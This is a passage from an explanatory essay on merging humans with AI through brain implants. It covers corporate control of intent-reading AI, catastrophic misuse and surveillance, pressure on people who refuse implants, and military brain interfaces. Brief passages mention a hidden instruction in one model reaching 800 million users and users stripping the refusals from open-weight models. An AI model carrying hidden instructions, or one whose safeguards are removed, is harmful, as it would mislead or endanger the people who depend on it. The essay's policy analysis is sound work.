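Altman is similarly involved in both OpenAI and Merge Labs. OpenAI doesn't own the lab but reportedly made the largest investment in its first funding round (Bowden, 2026, *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*). OpenAI also plans to work with the lab on AI models, and expects brain interfaces to use "AI operating systems" that interpret a person's intent from weak, noisy signals. Because these signals would be ambiguous, the company that trained the operating system would influence what its users appeared to want.

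*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) illustrates this dependence. Bashkansky imagines wearing a headband made by Conduit, the start-up she has joined. She looks at a graph and finds its labels confusing. Conduit's model guesses from her brain signals and what she tends to say that she wants new labels, and it sends that request to an OpenAI model without asking her. By 2030, in her scenario, AI companies train their models to read Conduit's encoding of her thoughts directly. She calls this AI "a natural, joyful extension of you", but her request passes through two companies' systems, and she would find it hard to check whether either company had altered it.

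The company that owns the technology can also fail or stop supporting it. Second Sight, an American company, sold implants that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. It stopped making them in 2019 and came close to collapse the next year, leaving hundreds of users without reliable repairs or upgrades. Someone who had merged with an AI could lose much of their ability to think and work if the company behind it did the same.

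Billions of human-AI pairs might also contain very few different AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that there might be only one to five leading companies, each running up to three top models in a million copies. He concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. If 8 billion people merged with ten models, each model would have about 800 million human partners. These people would have different wishes, but a fault or a hidden instruction in one model could affect all 800 million at once, leaving them without the independence that checks and balances require.

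A merged person could have much more control by running a freely available model on their own computer and refusing any update they didn't want. But they would have to give up the largest models, which need a data centre, and would still depend on the company that made the implant.

### What if everyone had dangerous abilities?

If merging made people much more able to do harm but no better protected from it, they could all be equally powerful and still be in great danger from each other. A planet full of Supermen would be safer, because Superman is bulletproof as well as strong, so one who turned violent could do only limited harm to the others.

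A simple calculation shows how large the danger might be. Suppose 8 billion people have merged, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of attempting a catastrophe, such as releasing an engineered virus. The expected number of attempts is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 a year

That makes about 800 attempts in a century. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over that time is about 1 − *e*^(−800*s*).

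| Share of attempts that succeed | Expected catastrophes in a century | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

To keep the chance below 1%, defenders would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 80,000.

The one-in-a-billion figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that merging would make everyone capable of a serious attempt. Someone who wanted to release a virus would also need a laboratory. An AI might refuse to help, which could prevent most attempts. But if the AI's developer decided what it would refuse, the developer would have the final say over what merged people could do. If users could remove the refusals, the estimate would return to 800 attempts. Giving people more complete control of their own AI therefore makes it harder to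 protect them from each other.

Spreading power protects people from a single tyrant, which is the danger Musk had in mind. Someone who wants to rule the world has a reason to give up if millions of others can stop them, but this gives no such reason to someone who wants to destroy the world and doesn't mind dying.

### Can defenders keep up?

Those who favour spreading power can reply that nearly all of the 8 billion would oppose people who misuse brain interfaces. Urban expects a much larger group of "good guys" to fight back against the misusers, and a giant "brain security" industry to grow up around the interfaces. Merged defenders could look for attacks, block them and limit the damage.

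Buterin has developed this idea in the most detail. He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He fears both that AI will kill everyone and that a government will use it to create a dictatorship nobody can escape. He therefore wants faster development of technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of everyone else.

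His plan for pandemics shows how this could work. Better ventilation and air filters would slow the spread of any virus, including one that nobody had identified. Automatic monitoring would detect an outbreak early. People around the world would then get, within a month, a vaccine they could spray into their own noses. Each measure would reduce the harm from an attack, and none would require the police to find the attacker first. He also wants more secure phones and computers, and better ways to recognise scams and false information.

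Buterin supports air filters and vaccines as protection against attackers, but he also supports brain-computer interfaces as a way to keep humans involved. He thinks that even a stable balance among many superintelligent AIs could leave humans as pets. An interface could shorten the exchange between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds, and if people gave feedback at each step, they would have less reason to leave the planning to the AI.

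He recognises that interfaces could give powerful people a further advantage, and that a device that can read from and write to the brain is dangerous. He would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development, so that outsiders could inspect the designs. This would help with the problem of ownership, though users would still need someone to make and implant the devices. His follow-up a year after the essay, republished by ChainCatcher, mentions that open-source imaging tools have uses in brain interfaces.

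Defence has a large advantage when one person's solution can protect everybody. A programmer who fixes a flaw in a popular web browser can protect a billion people within days. Defending against biological attacks is harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a virus copies itself while a cure is slow and complicated to develop, so most of the damage might come before any cure was ready. More powerful AI may not solve this problem. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an AI that predicts the behaviour of proteins very well but still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but treats the overall balance between attack and defence as an open question.

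Buterin doesn't rely only on decentralised defence. According to Coinlive, his follow-up proposed making the users, providers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm, and creating a way to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if defence couldn't keep up with attack. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning these materials would have been almost impossible, and the method would have become known. Hundreds of cities might have been destroyed even if almost nobody wanted to destroy one.

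Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. At present, governments can't reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, countries can't reliably cooperate on the most serious problems, and people's motives vary enormously. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion.

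If a technology is so destructive that one user could cause a catastrophe, reducing the number of people who want to use it from 8,000 to 4,000 would make little difference. Bostrom supports developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, much as Buterin does, and recommends better monitoring of disease. But he doesn't think these measures can solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defense however far technology advances.

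He describes surveillance as the general solution to attacks by individuals. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would scan for suspicious activity, and officials could send the police. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He doesn't recommend the system outright, and he acknowledges its serious dangers.

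Merging would make this system easier to build, since an implant that read people's intentions would reveal far more than a camera around the neck. A government alarmed by the 800 attempts might demand access to the implants, and the effort to spread power would then end with one organisation monitoring everyone's brain.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the world isn't vulnerable in this sense. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more able to cause harm, and he warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes. His objection is a good reason not to build a surveillance state now, but it is less reassuring about a plan to give everyone superintelligence, because past data come from a world in which nobody had it.

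### Other ways to spread power

Urban's comparison with democracy leaves out how democracies handle dangerous things. Citizens share control of the army through elections without each owning missiles. People can likewise share decisions about AI without each having a superintelligence.

Public ownership could spread power over AI. A government or public fund could own part of the leading AI companies, pay every citizen a dividend and let voters choose the people who set the companies' goals. Nobody would need an implant, and owning a share in an AI company wouldn't help anyone make a virus. But the government might keep control for itself, as both Musk and Buterin fear.

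Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to Musk's idea. They spread the ability to use AI without requiring surgery, and the developer can't take it back. But users can also remove a model's refusals, which raises the same problem of misuse. Publishing a flaw in a computer program often helps defenders because the maker can fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against assuming that publishing AI research will also help defenders. OpenAI's original plan depended on that assumption.

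Governments could also limit the power of AI's owners by law. They could forbid an AI developer from controlling the company that makes its users' implants, require every device to work with rival AIs, and give users the right to refuse updates. Merged people would need such laws at least as much as anyone else, because they would find it harder to leave a bad supplier. In *Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues present a more ambitious road map, in which the US government acts to avoid both disaster and a permanent "techno-oligarchy". They describe it as a wish list, and it depends on a government with unusual foresight.

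Hyperdimensional, which favours merging, objects that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. But if Bostrom is right, a world where everyone had merged might need even more surveillance. As long as training the most powerful AI takes enormous data centres, a government can enforce limits by monitoring those instead of 8 billion people. Limits would lose some of this advantage if small groups could build superintelligence on ordinary computers, which Buterin expects to happen eventually unless a world government is powerful enough to stop them.

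## What would happen to people who decline to merge?

Musk wants a brain implant to be available to anyone who chooses it, which implies that people would also be allowed to refuse. But competition could put those who refuse at such a disadvantage that they would no longer be choosing freely, even if everyone could afford an implant.

### How a free choice becomes a forced one

An advantage is positional if it is worth having because other people lack it. A place near the front of a queue is positional, because not everyone can be near the front. Good eyesight mostly isn't, because you see just as well after your neighbour gets glasses.

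Suppose two architects, Anna and Ben, compete for the same clients, and each must decide whether to get an implant that merges them with an AI. Each number is a rating of how well one person's life goes overall, including income, health and independence.

| | Ben abstains | Ben merges |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna abstains** | Anna 3, Ben 3 | Anna 1, Ben 4 |
| **Anna merges** | Anna 4, Ben 1 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

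If Ben abstains, Anna gets 4 by merging and 3 by abstaining. If Ben merges, she gets 2 by merging and 1 by abstaining. So merging is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. They both merge and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained.

In this example, the implant leaves its owner 1 point worse off through surgery, upkeep and dependence on the supplier, but it also moves 2 points' worth of clients from an unmerged rival to a merged one. When both merge, no clients move and each person is 1 point worse off. More generally, let *g* be the value of merging in itself and *t* the value a merged person takes from an unmerged rival. Here *g* is −1 and *t* is 2. Each person gains by merging if *g* + *t* is more than zero, but if *g* is less than zero, both are worse off when both merge than when neither does.

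The outcome is different if the architects get 5 each when both merge, instead of 2. This might happen if merged architects could work together to produce much better buildings, so that an implant, like a telephone, is more useful when other people have one. Each architect still does best by merging, but both now end up better off than they were before merging, so they are no longer trapped.

The pressure to merge remains, though. If Ben refuses while Anna merges, his payoff is still 1. A world of merged people could be better for nearly everyone in it and still be bad for those who refuse.

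Which version fits Musk's argument depends on what kind of control merging provides. Everyone could gain from humanity's control over AI, whereas influence over other people is positional, because doubling everyone's influence leaves each person's share unchanged. If merging kept humans in charge of AI, the second version would be closer to the truth. But if the AI in each pair ends up making the decisions, the first version will apply, even though people will have paid for the implants.

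### Kurzweil's servants and Warwick's cows

In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) says that people who stay biological would hardly notice what had happened. Machine intelligence would look to them like "transcendent servants" that met all their material and emotional needs. Looking after them would take a tiny fraction of non-biological civilisation's mental output, and they would be unaware of much of the rest. He didn't expect many people to hold out for long, and said of putting machines in the brain that "ultimately we'll all be doing this".

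Supporting unaugmented people would take few resources, which is reassuring because even a civilisation that cared only slightly about them could treat them well. But Kurzweil also expected mental output to become the main measure of economic value, and these people would supply almost none of it. They also couldn't object to decisions they never noticed. Kurzweil calls the machines servants, but people who couldn't follow the machines' work or dismiss them, as an employer can with a servant, would be more like wards with generous guardians.

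Warwick was much gloomier about people who decline to merge. "I guess they'll be some sort of subspecies," he told Scientific American, and compared them to cows. The Register mocked the remark in *Captain Cyborg plans to milk you, human scum* (2008). Warwick thought people without implants wouldn't be able to communicate with the superintelligent machines at the top of society. That reason is weak now that anyone can talk to an AI in ordinary language.

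Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, asks whether people whose brains are part machine would keep traditional human morals, or would come to see unenhanced humans the way humans now see cows or chimpanzees. He admits that his answer depends on which side he is on. As long as he is enhanced, he is happy with the situation, but "those who wish to remain human however may not be so happy".

In the same article, Warwick suggests that people who refuse to merge may lose status, but he also gives them a reason to refuse. He writes that someone wearing glasses remains autonomous even if the glasses contain a computer, but that linking a person's nervous system to a network allows their autonomy to be compromised. He wonders whether merged people might become "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network".

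### Bostrom on what competition removes

People could lose more than status. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition among uploaded minds could remove what people value most. The uploads first buy arithmetic from a specialised module when they do their accounts, then hire another module to put their thoughts into words, and eventually one to manage their personal lives. Anyone who prefers to do these things unaided is like a person who knits their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to competitors.

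Bostrom thinks this could end in a rich, technologically advanced society with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious, but endless drudgery leaves no room for friendship, jokes or art. He raises these possibilities to challenge the assumption that evolution and technology naturally lead somewhere good, not to predict either one.

He also points out that a group can be outcompeted without dying out, if it keeps its numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose refusers and merged people start with half the world's wealth each, and the refusers' wealth grows by 2% a year while the merged people's grows by 10%. After 50 years the refusers are 2.7 times as rich as they were, but they own only about 2% of the total. They might live very comfortably if the owners of the other 98% continued to respect their property. Bostrom doubts they would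 do so indefinitely.

People may merge before they have fallen behind. Bostrom argues that a country that expects to be outcompeted may give up the activities it values before any rival has overtaken it. Similarly, Anna could merge in her thirties because she expects younger architects to merge later.

His remedy is to change what competition rewards. Governments could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and use the money to support people who keep them. In Anna and Ben's original game, a tax of just over 1 on merging would be enough. Merging would then give each of them less than 3 if the other abstained and less than 1 if the other merged, so both would abstain. But the government would have to know which game they were playing. If each would get 5 when both merged, the same tax might stop them from merging.

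Bostrom thinks only a global authority or agreement could make a tax on efficiency last, because a country that imposed one by itself would lose ground to countries that didn't. Military rivalry makes this even harder. But his scenario is far more extreme than a world of brain implants. An uploaded mind can copy itself almost instantly, so an efficient type could take over within days. People with implants would still need about two decades to raise a child and could have only one career at a time, so laws and customs would have much longer to adapt.

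### An overclass of enhanced humans

The bioethicist Nick Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people should collectively prevent radical enhancement. The book criticises four transhumanists, including Kurzweil and Bostrom. Another, James Hughes, reconsidered the book in October 2026.

*Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) summarises the argument that people's values come from the kind of beings they are, so they have no reason to want abilities that would turn them into something else. On this view, radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. They would threaten the autonomy of ordinary people even if they were kind, because someone who depends on a benevolent power they can't understand is still under its rule. By the same reasoning, Kurzweil's servants would be objectionable however well they did their work.

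Hughes now thinks the danger Agar described is real but comes from machines rather than enhanced humans. Human enhancement has been gradual, from spectacles and vaccines to cochlear implants and weight-loss drugs, and none of these created a new species. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and pays taxes. People also get enhancements one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund. Superintelligent machines, by contrast, are arriving all at once, built for profit by companies that don't fully understand them. Hughes wants a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which democratic governments would examine machine minds cautiously and extend their legal status as they earned people's trust.

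This answer is convincing for enhancements such as a hearing implant or a treatment for dementia, which don't put other people at a disadvantage. It is less convincing when an enhancement gives people an edge over others, because a gradual process can still force people to take part. If each year's implant puts those without it slightly further behind, people may accept 20 small steps that they would have refused as a single large one.

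Hughes's distinction between enhanced humans and machine minds also fails in the case Musk has in mind, because a merger in the strict sense would join a voter to a superintelligence. Under Hughes's policy, the person would already be a citizen, but the AI would still need to be admitted. If the two act as one, a government can't let the person vote and exclude the AI. It would have to decide whether the vote was still the person's own, and Hughes's examples don't help with that decision.

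### What happened with phones, stimulants and AI at work

Once most people had smartphones, some car parks stopped taking coins, and some banks and employers began to confirm logins through an app. No law required anyone to own a smartphone, and each of these decisions probably made sense to whoever made it. Together, they made life harder for people without one, even though nobody was competing with them.

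By contrast, most universities and employers have never expected people to take stimulant drugs. Some students take medicines meant for attention disorders so that they can study for longer, and a classmate who won't may feel at a disadvantage in an exam. But the drugs usually need a prescription, carry health risks, and have doubtful benefits for healthy people. Implants also need doctors and regulators, so an expectation that people will have one might develop slowly or not at all.

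Employers' demands that staff use AI are the best current evidence of how this sort of pressure builds, though the AI is ordinary software. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese report from June, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that expects AI to write more than 80% of its programmers' code and marks them down each quarter if they miss that target. The head of Xiaomi's AI model team said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 exchanges a day with an AI could resign. The consulting firm Accenture has linked promotion to AI use, according to the Financial Times. Some programmers at small companies pay up to about 1,000 yuan a month for the AI themselves.

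Some of these demands reward AI use whether or not it helps. When Meta ranked its staff by how many tokens they had used, programmers wasted tokens to climb the list. The ranking came down after two days, but the company kept counting. A place on such a list is a purely positional advantage, so if everyone uses twice as many tokens, the order stays the same and the bill doubles. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some American employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or log a certain amount of time with AI.

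Refusing seems to put people at a disadvantage. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) reports Gallup data in which workers who didn't use AI were significantly more likely to be laid off, especially in technology companies. Refusing may not have caused the layoffs, though. For example, companies may use AI least in the jobs they already plan to cut.

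Workers also face some pressure not to use AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them. He also reports experiments in which supervisors, without considering the quality of the work, trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee hadn't used AI and only 24% of the time if the employee had. People with implants might meet the same suspicion, and in some jobs clients might prefer an unaugmented professional.

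Use keeps growing, even among people with misgivings. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Half of the adults without jobs were also weekly users, so pressure from employers can't explain all of this use. Many people presumably find the software useful.

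### How many people want a brain implant?

Most people say they don't want a brain implant. Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2016 and again in 2021 whether they would want an implant that improved how they process information. Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) gives the 2021 results, and Fortune (2022) gives the sample size. For the 2016 survey, UPI (2016) gives the sample and McKnight's Senior Living gives the answers. YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider a brain chip. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) asked people in Britain what kind of device, if any, they would consider for improving abilities such as memory and attention.

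| Survey | Date | Sample | Open to an implant | Not open to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | March 2016 | 4,726 US adults | 32% | 66% |
| Pew Research Center | 2021 | 10,260 US adults | 20% | 78% |
| El-Osta and colleagues | December 2023 to March 2024 | 806 UK adults | 13% | 45% rejected any BCI |
| YouGov | February 2024 | 500 to 2,002 adults in each of 17 markets | 20% overall; US 11%, Britain 11%, India 38% | US 76%, Britain 79% |

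Americans may have become less keen between 2016 and 2021, but Pew also changed the wording of its question. YouGov's Indian sample covered only cities. Most of the British volunteers came from an online panel, and two thirds of them had degrees.

People seem to object mainly to surgery they don't medically need. Of the 806 people in the British survey, 632 would consider an implant if they were completely paralysed. To improve their minds, 103 would consider an implant and almost half would consider a non-invasive device. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) gives the most recent figures, which are from November 2026 and also concern devices that need no surgery. Of 500 US consumers, 39% were interested in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices controlled by thought. The survey came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm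 that expects brain devices to become a consumer market.

Moral disapproval, as well as fear of the operation, affects whether people would use a BCI. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 1,142 and 1,201 people in Germany, that described BCIs with different purposes and users. How morally acceptable participants found each use statistically accounted for the differences in their own willingness to use the device. In a preliminary study, people were less willing to use BCIs that improved thinking than BCIs that helped with movement or the senses.

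None of these surveys can measure what people would do once their rivals had implants. Anna could truthfully tell a pollster she didn't want one and still book the operation a week after Ben's. The Americans Pew surveyed seem to have expected something like this. Only 20% wanted an implant, but 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one if implants became widespread.

### What the law offers refusers

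Some US states have passed laws forbidding employers to require implants, as Pew Research Center notes. California's law, in force since 2008, forbids anyone to require, coerce or compel another person to accept an identification device under the skin, and counts making a job or promotion conditional on the device as coercion. Legislators were thinking of identity chips like the one Warwick put in his arm, so a court might have to decide whether the law covers a brain implant.

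Laws against mandatory implants protect people from an employer who tells them to get an implant or leave. They do much less against an employer who promotes whoever produces the most. If merged architects finish twice as many buildings, an architect who declined to merge will lose his job for being slow. To protect him, the law would have to compensate him or forbid his employer to reward the extra work, which few voters would support.

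Laws on brain data don't fill this gap, because people who refuse a device have no brain data to protect. In a presentation to Germany's ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2026), the ethicist Marcello Ienca argued that current rules, including the EU's data protection regulation and Chile's protections, focus on raw data and neglect what companies do with it. He thinks this leaves non-medical neurotechnology under-regulated, but better rules would help only people who have a device.

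Legislators could do more for people who refuse to merge by reducing the disadvantages of refusing. They could require public services to remain usable without an implant, much as some places require shops to accept cash, and reserve certain roles, such as jury service, for people whose judgement doesn't depend on a company's AI. They could also guarantee everyone an income. In the original game, if Ben could keep his 3 after Anna merged, he would have no reason to follow her, because merging would give him only 2.

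### Merging out of fear

Musk's warning that people will either merge with AI or be left behind could be self-fulfilling. It gives each listener a reason to merge before others do, whether or not merging keeps humans in control of AI. If enough people act on it, those who decline may fall behind simply because the others merged.

Someone who gets an implant because they are afraid of losing their livelihood has already lost some of the control that merging was meant to preserve, because they have let their competitors decide whether they get one. They might still be glad of it afterwards, as many people are glad of skills they learned only because a job required them. But they would have to accept the supplier's terms, whereas someone who could make a living without an implant could insist on a read-only device or turn down an update that changes what the AI pursues.

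Even an off switch would be less useful to them if their competitors left their implants on. In Pew's survey, 59% of Americans said implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Anna could turn hers off every evening, but Ben would win clients from her overnight if he left his on.

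## Do soldiers need neural interfaces to keep up with machines?

The pressure to connect people to machines may be strongest among soldiers, because an army that falls behind can lose a war, whereas Anna and Ben risked losing clients.

The military version of the argument is that AI and autonomous weapons may make battles move faster than people can react. Armies still want a human in the loop, meaning that a machine can't take certain actions, such as firing, until a person approves them. According to the argument, that person will be too slow to matter unless their brain is linked directly to the machines.

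*Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020) sets out this reasoning for RAND, a research institute that advises the US military. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which war outpaces human decisions a "battlefield singularity", and some American ones call it "hyperwar". If they are right that war will reach this point, Binnendijk and colleagues write, brain-computer interfaces may be "the only way" for people to stay effectively involved in decisions.

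Unlike Musk's argument, the military argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a missile can be too fast for people to react to without being intelligent. Its conclusion is also narrower. If an officer could keep control of a missile battery, that would be little evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

### What military planners have proposed

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called N3 in 2018 to build brain interfaces for healthy soldiers. DARPA's *Next Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes the target as a portable device that would work without surgery. It would read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. That volume is a cube about 2.5 millimetres on each side, though a soldier could wear several devices at once.

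DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names the six teams it funded, including Battelle, Carnegie Mellon and Rice University, and mentions drone swarms and cyber defence as possible uses. DARPA wanted working technology in four years, which one funded researcher called "an aggressive timeline", according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. The programme is now complete, but DARPA's summary lists its targets and no results.

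*Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), a year-long study for the Pentagon that isn't official policy, was more ambitious. It predicted that special forces, pilots and drone operators would be using neural implants by 2030, and many more soldiers by 2050. The 2030 date now looks very optimistic, since Neuralink's users in November 2026 all had severe disabilities. The study also said that two-way links between brains and machines could eventually dispel the "fog" of war.

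British and German defence planners published *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* in 2021. Drone Wars' *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation* (2021), a critical summary by a campaign group, reports that the planners regard humans as the "weakest link" in modern warfare. The planners argue that unmanned systems could greatly increase what one person can do in combat, but only with much better interfaces. That is a reason to want more fighting power from each soldier, but it doesn't show that the soldier would have more control over what the machines do.

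There is less public evidence about China. Binnendijk and colleagues report that devices for monitoring people's performance and emotions are increasingly common there, including in factories, on public transport and in the military. Putney, then a doctoral candidate at Georgia Tech, argued that China was better placed than the United States to exploit BCIs for military use. Many people in Emanuel's study group believed that rivals would accept enhancements that Americans would reject, but the group admitted that this belief was unverified and rested on anecdotes about individual scientists. Such fears can still speed up a programme, even if the rival is doing very little.

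### Flying drones, watching soldiers and authorising force

Military planners want brain interfaces for at least three tasks, and only one of them bears on whether people stay in control.

Researchers have made the most progress on steering machines. Binnendijk and colleagues describe a paralysed woman who operated flight simulators through an implant and laboratory systems that let a user control drones with brain signals. A soldier who could direct drones this way would have both hands free for a rifle. But somebody must still decide what the drones are for. Better steering doesn't help with that decision, and it matters less as drones become able to fly themselves.

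Interfaces could also monitor soldiers. The US Army has worked on helmets with EEG sensors, and the Air Force on a camera system in a pilot's helmet that measures workload and stress. Such monitoring might stop an exhausted gunner from making a deadly mistake, but it mainly gives commanders more control over their soldiers. Binnendijk and colleagues worry that senior officers would use the readings to overrule squad leaders, who have spent months learning how each member of the team copes.

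The third task is authorising force, which means deciding whether to attack a particular target. A commander who approves or refuses every strike has more control over the killing than an operator who skilfully flies forty drones while software picks the targets. This is true even if the commander has never flown a drone and the operator is far better connected to the machines.

In July 2018 RAND invited military and technical experts to a one-day game to find out which brain-computer interfaces soldiers might want. The players worked through two urban fights, clearing a building and surviving an ambush, and chose from a list of imagined tools. They most often chose tools for making decisions with machines, controlling systems directly and improving physical performance. Yet many of those with operational experience insisted that a human with a rifle would still do the shooting in the building,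 because the task needed judgement and accountability. Giving the enemy automated lethal weapons also raised doubts about whether an interface could make up for the time people need to decide. The game couldn't test whether the tools would work, because nobody had built them.

### How far does a missile travel while someone decides?

Someone who already knows what to do and is only waiting for a signal takes about a quarter of a second to press a button. In that time, a missile flying at 1 km per second travels 250 metres. Part of the delay comes from moving the hand. An interface that detected the intention and skipped the movement might save a tenth of a second, in which the missile travels 100 metres. The interface's own delay would use up half of that saving if it met N3's target of 50 milliseconds.

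Deciding whether to fire takes much longer, because an officer may have to work out whether a dot on a radar screen is a missile or an airliner. Suppose this takes ten seconds and the interface adds no delay.

| Step | Time | Distance the missile travels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether to fire | 10 seconds | 10 km |
| Reacting with a button | 0.25 seconds | 250 m |
| Reacting through an interface | 0.15 seconds | 150 m |

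If we ignore the time the defensive weapon needs, the officer with the button must detect the missile at least 10.25 km away, and the officer with the interface at least 10.15 km away. The interface makes a difference only if the missile first appears in the 100 metres between those distances. If it appears further away, both officers have time to decide, and if it appears closer, neither does.

An interface might also shorten the time the officer needs to make a judgement. Binnendijk and colleagues cite laboratory studies suggesting that BCIs could make decisions faster and more accurate, and they imagine AI sending its analysis of a drone's data straight to the relevant parts of an operator's brain. If the officer spent three of the ten seconds searching a screen for information, eliminating the search would save 3 km, 30 times as much as skipping the hand movement. Saving search time is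 a better reason to want a military interface than speeding up reactions. But a better screen might also save most of those three seconds, since people's eyes already take in far more than they can use. The officer would still need the other seven seconds to think. Binnendijk and colleagues themselves doubt that a decision made fast enough for such a war would allow reasonable moral judgement.

Attackers usually have more time than defenders, but they may have too many decisions to make. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI might produce targets faster than people could verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets a day and an officer needs ten minutes to check each one. That is about 167 hours of work, or a day's work for 21 officers on eight-hour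 shifts. An interface that saved a tenth of a second on each approval would save 100 seconds a day. An army that wanted people to check its targets properly could assign more officers or attack fewer targets, and a ten-minute delay would rarely matter when the target was a building.

### Setting the limits beforehand

Navies have defended ships against fast missiles for decades without connecting anyone's brain to a weapon. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic, and the crew can switch it off again. People use their judgement in the minutes or hours before an attack, and the gun acts within the limits they have set.

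Setting limits in advance works best at sea, where few harmless objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile. It is much harder to write limits that fit everything that might happen in a city or under a busy air route.

Requiring a human to approve each shot isn't always safer, though. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Pressing the button took very little of that time. The soldiers needed better information about the aircraft, and perhaps more reason to doubt the computer.

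US policy appears to allow for limits of this kind. A Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Pentagon kept when it revised the directive in 2023. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a crew that chose sensible limits in advance could comply. Emanuel and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which the US rules of engagement "require a human in the loop for lethal actions". The difference matters for the military argument because faster weapons create a need for faster people if a person must approve every shot, but a need for carefully chosen limits if people can exercise their judgement earlier.

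American politicians were still arguing about rules for military AI in 2026. In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That month, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, described a provision that Senator Mark Kelly had added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval, which does not make the rules law. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to the more basic difficulty that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

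The Pentagon is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to reach initial operation by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission, which is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission doesn't mention brain interfaces. The Pentagon may be working on them elsewhere, but it is clearly addressing the problem of speed with more autonomous machines.

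### When a signal is misread, jammed or hacked

One of the tools RAND imagined might launch a weapon or shut down a system when its user thought of doing so. To save the most time, such a device would have to act on the earliest useful signal in the brain, which might come before the soldier had finished thinking. For example, a soldier may recognise a rifle a moment before noticing that the person holding it is trying to surrender.

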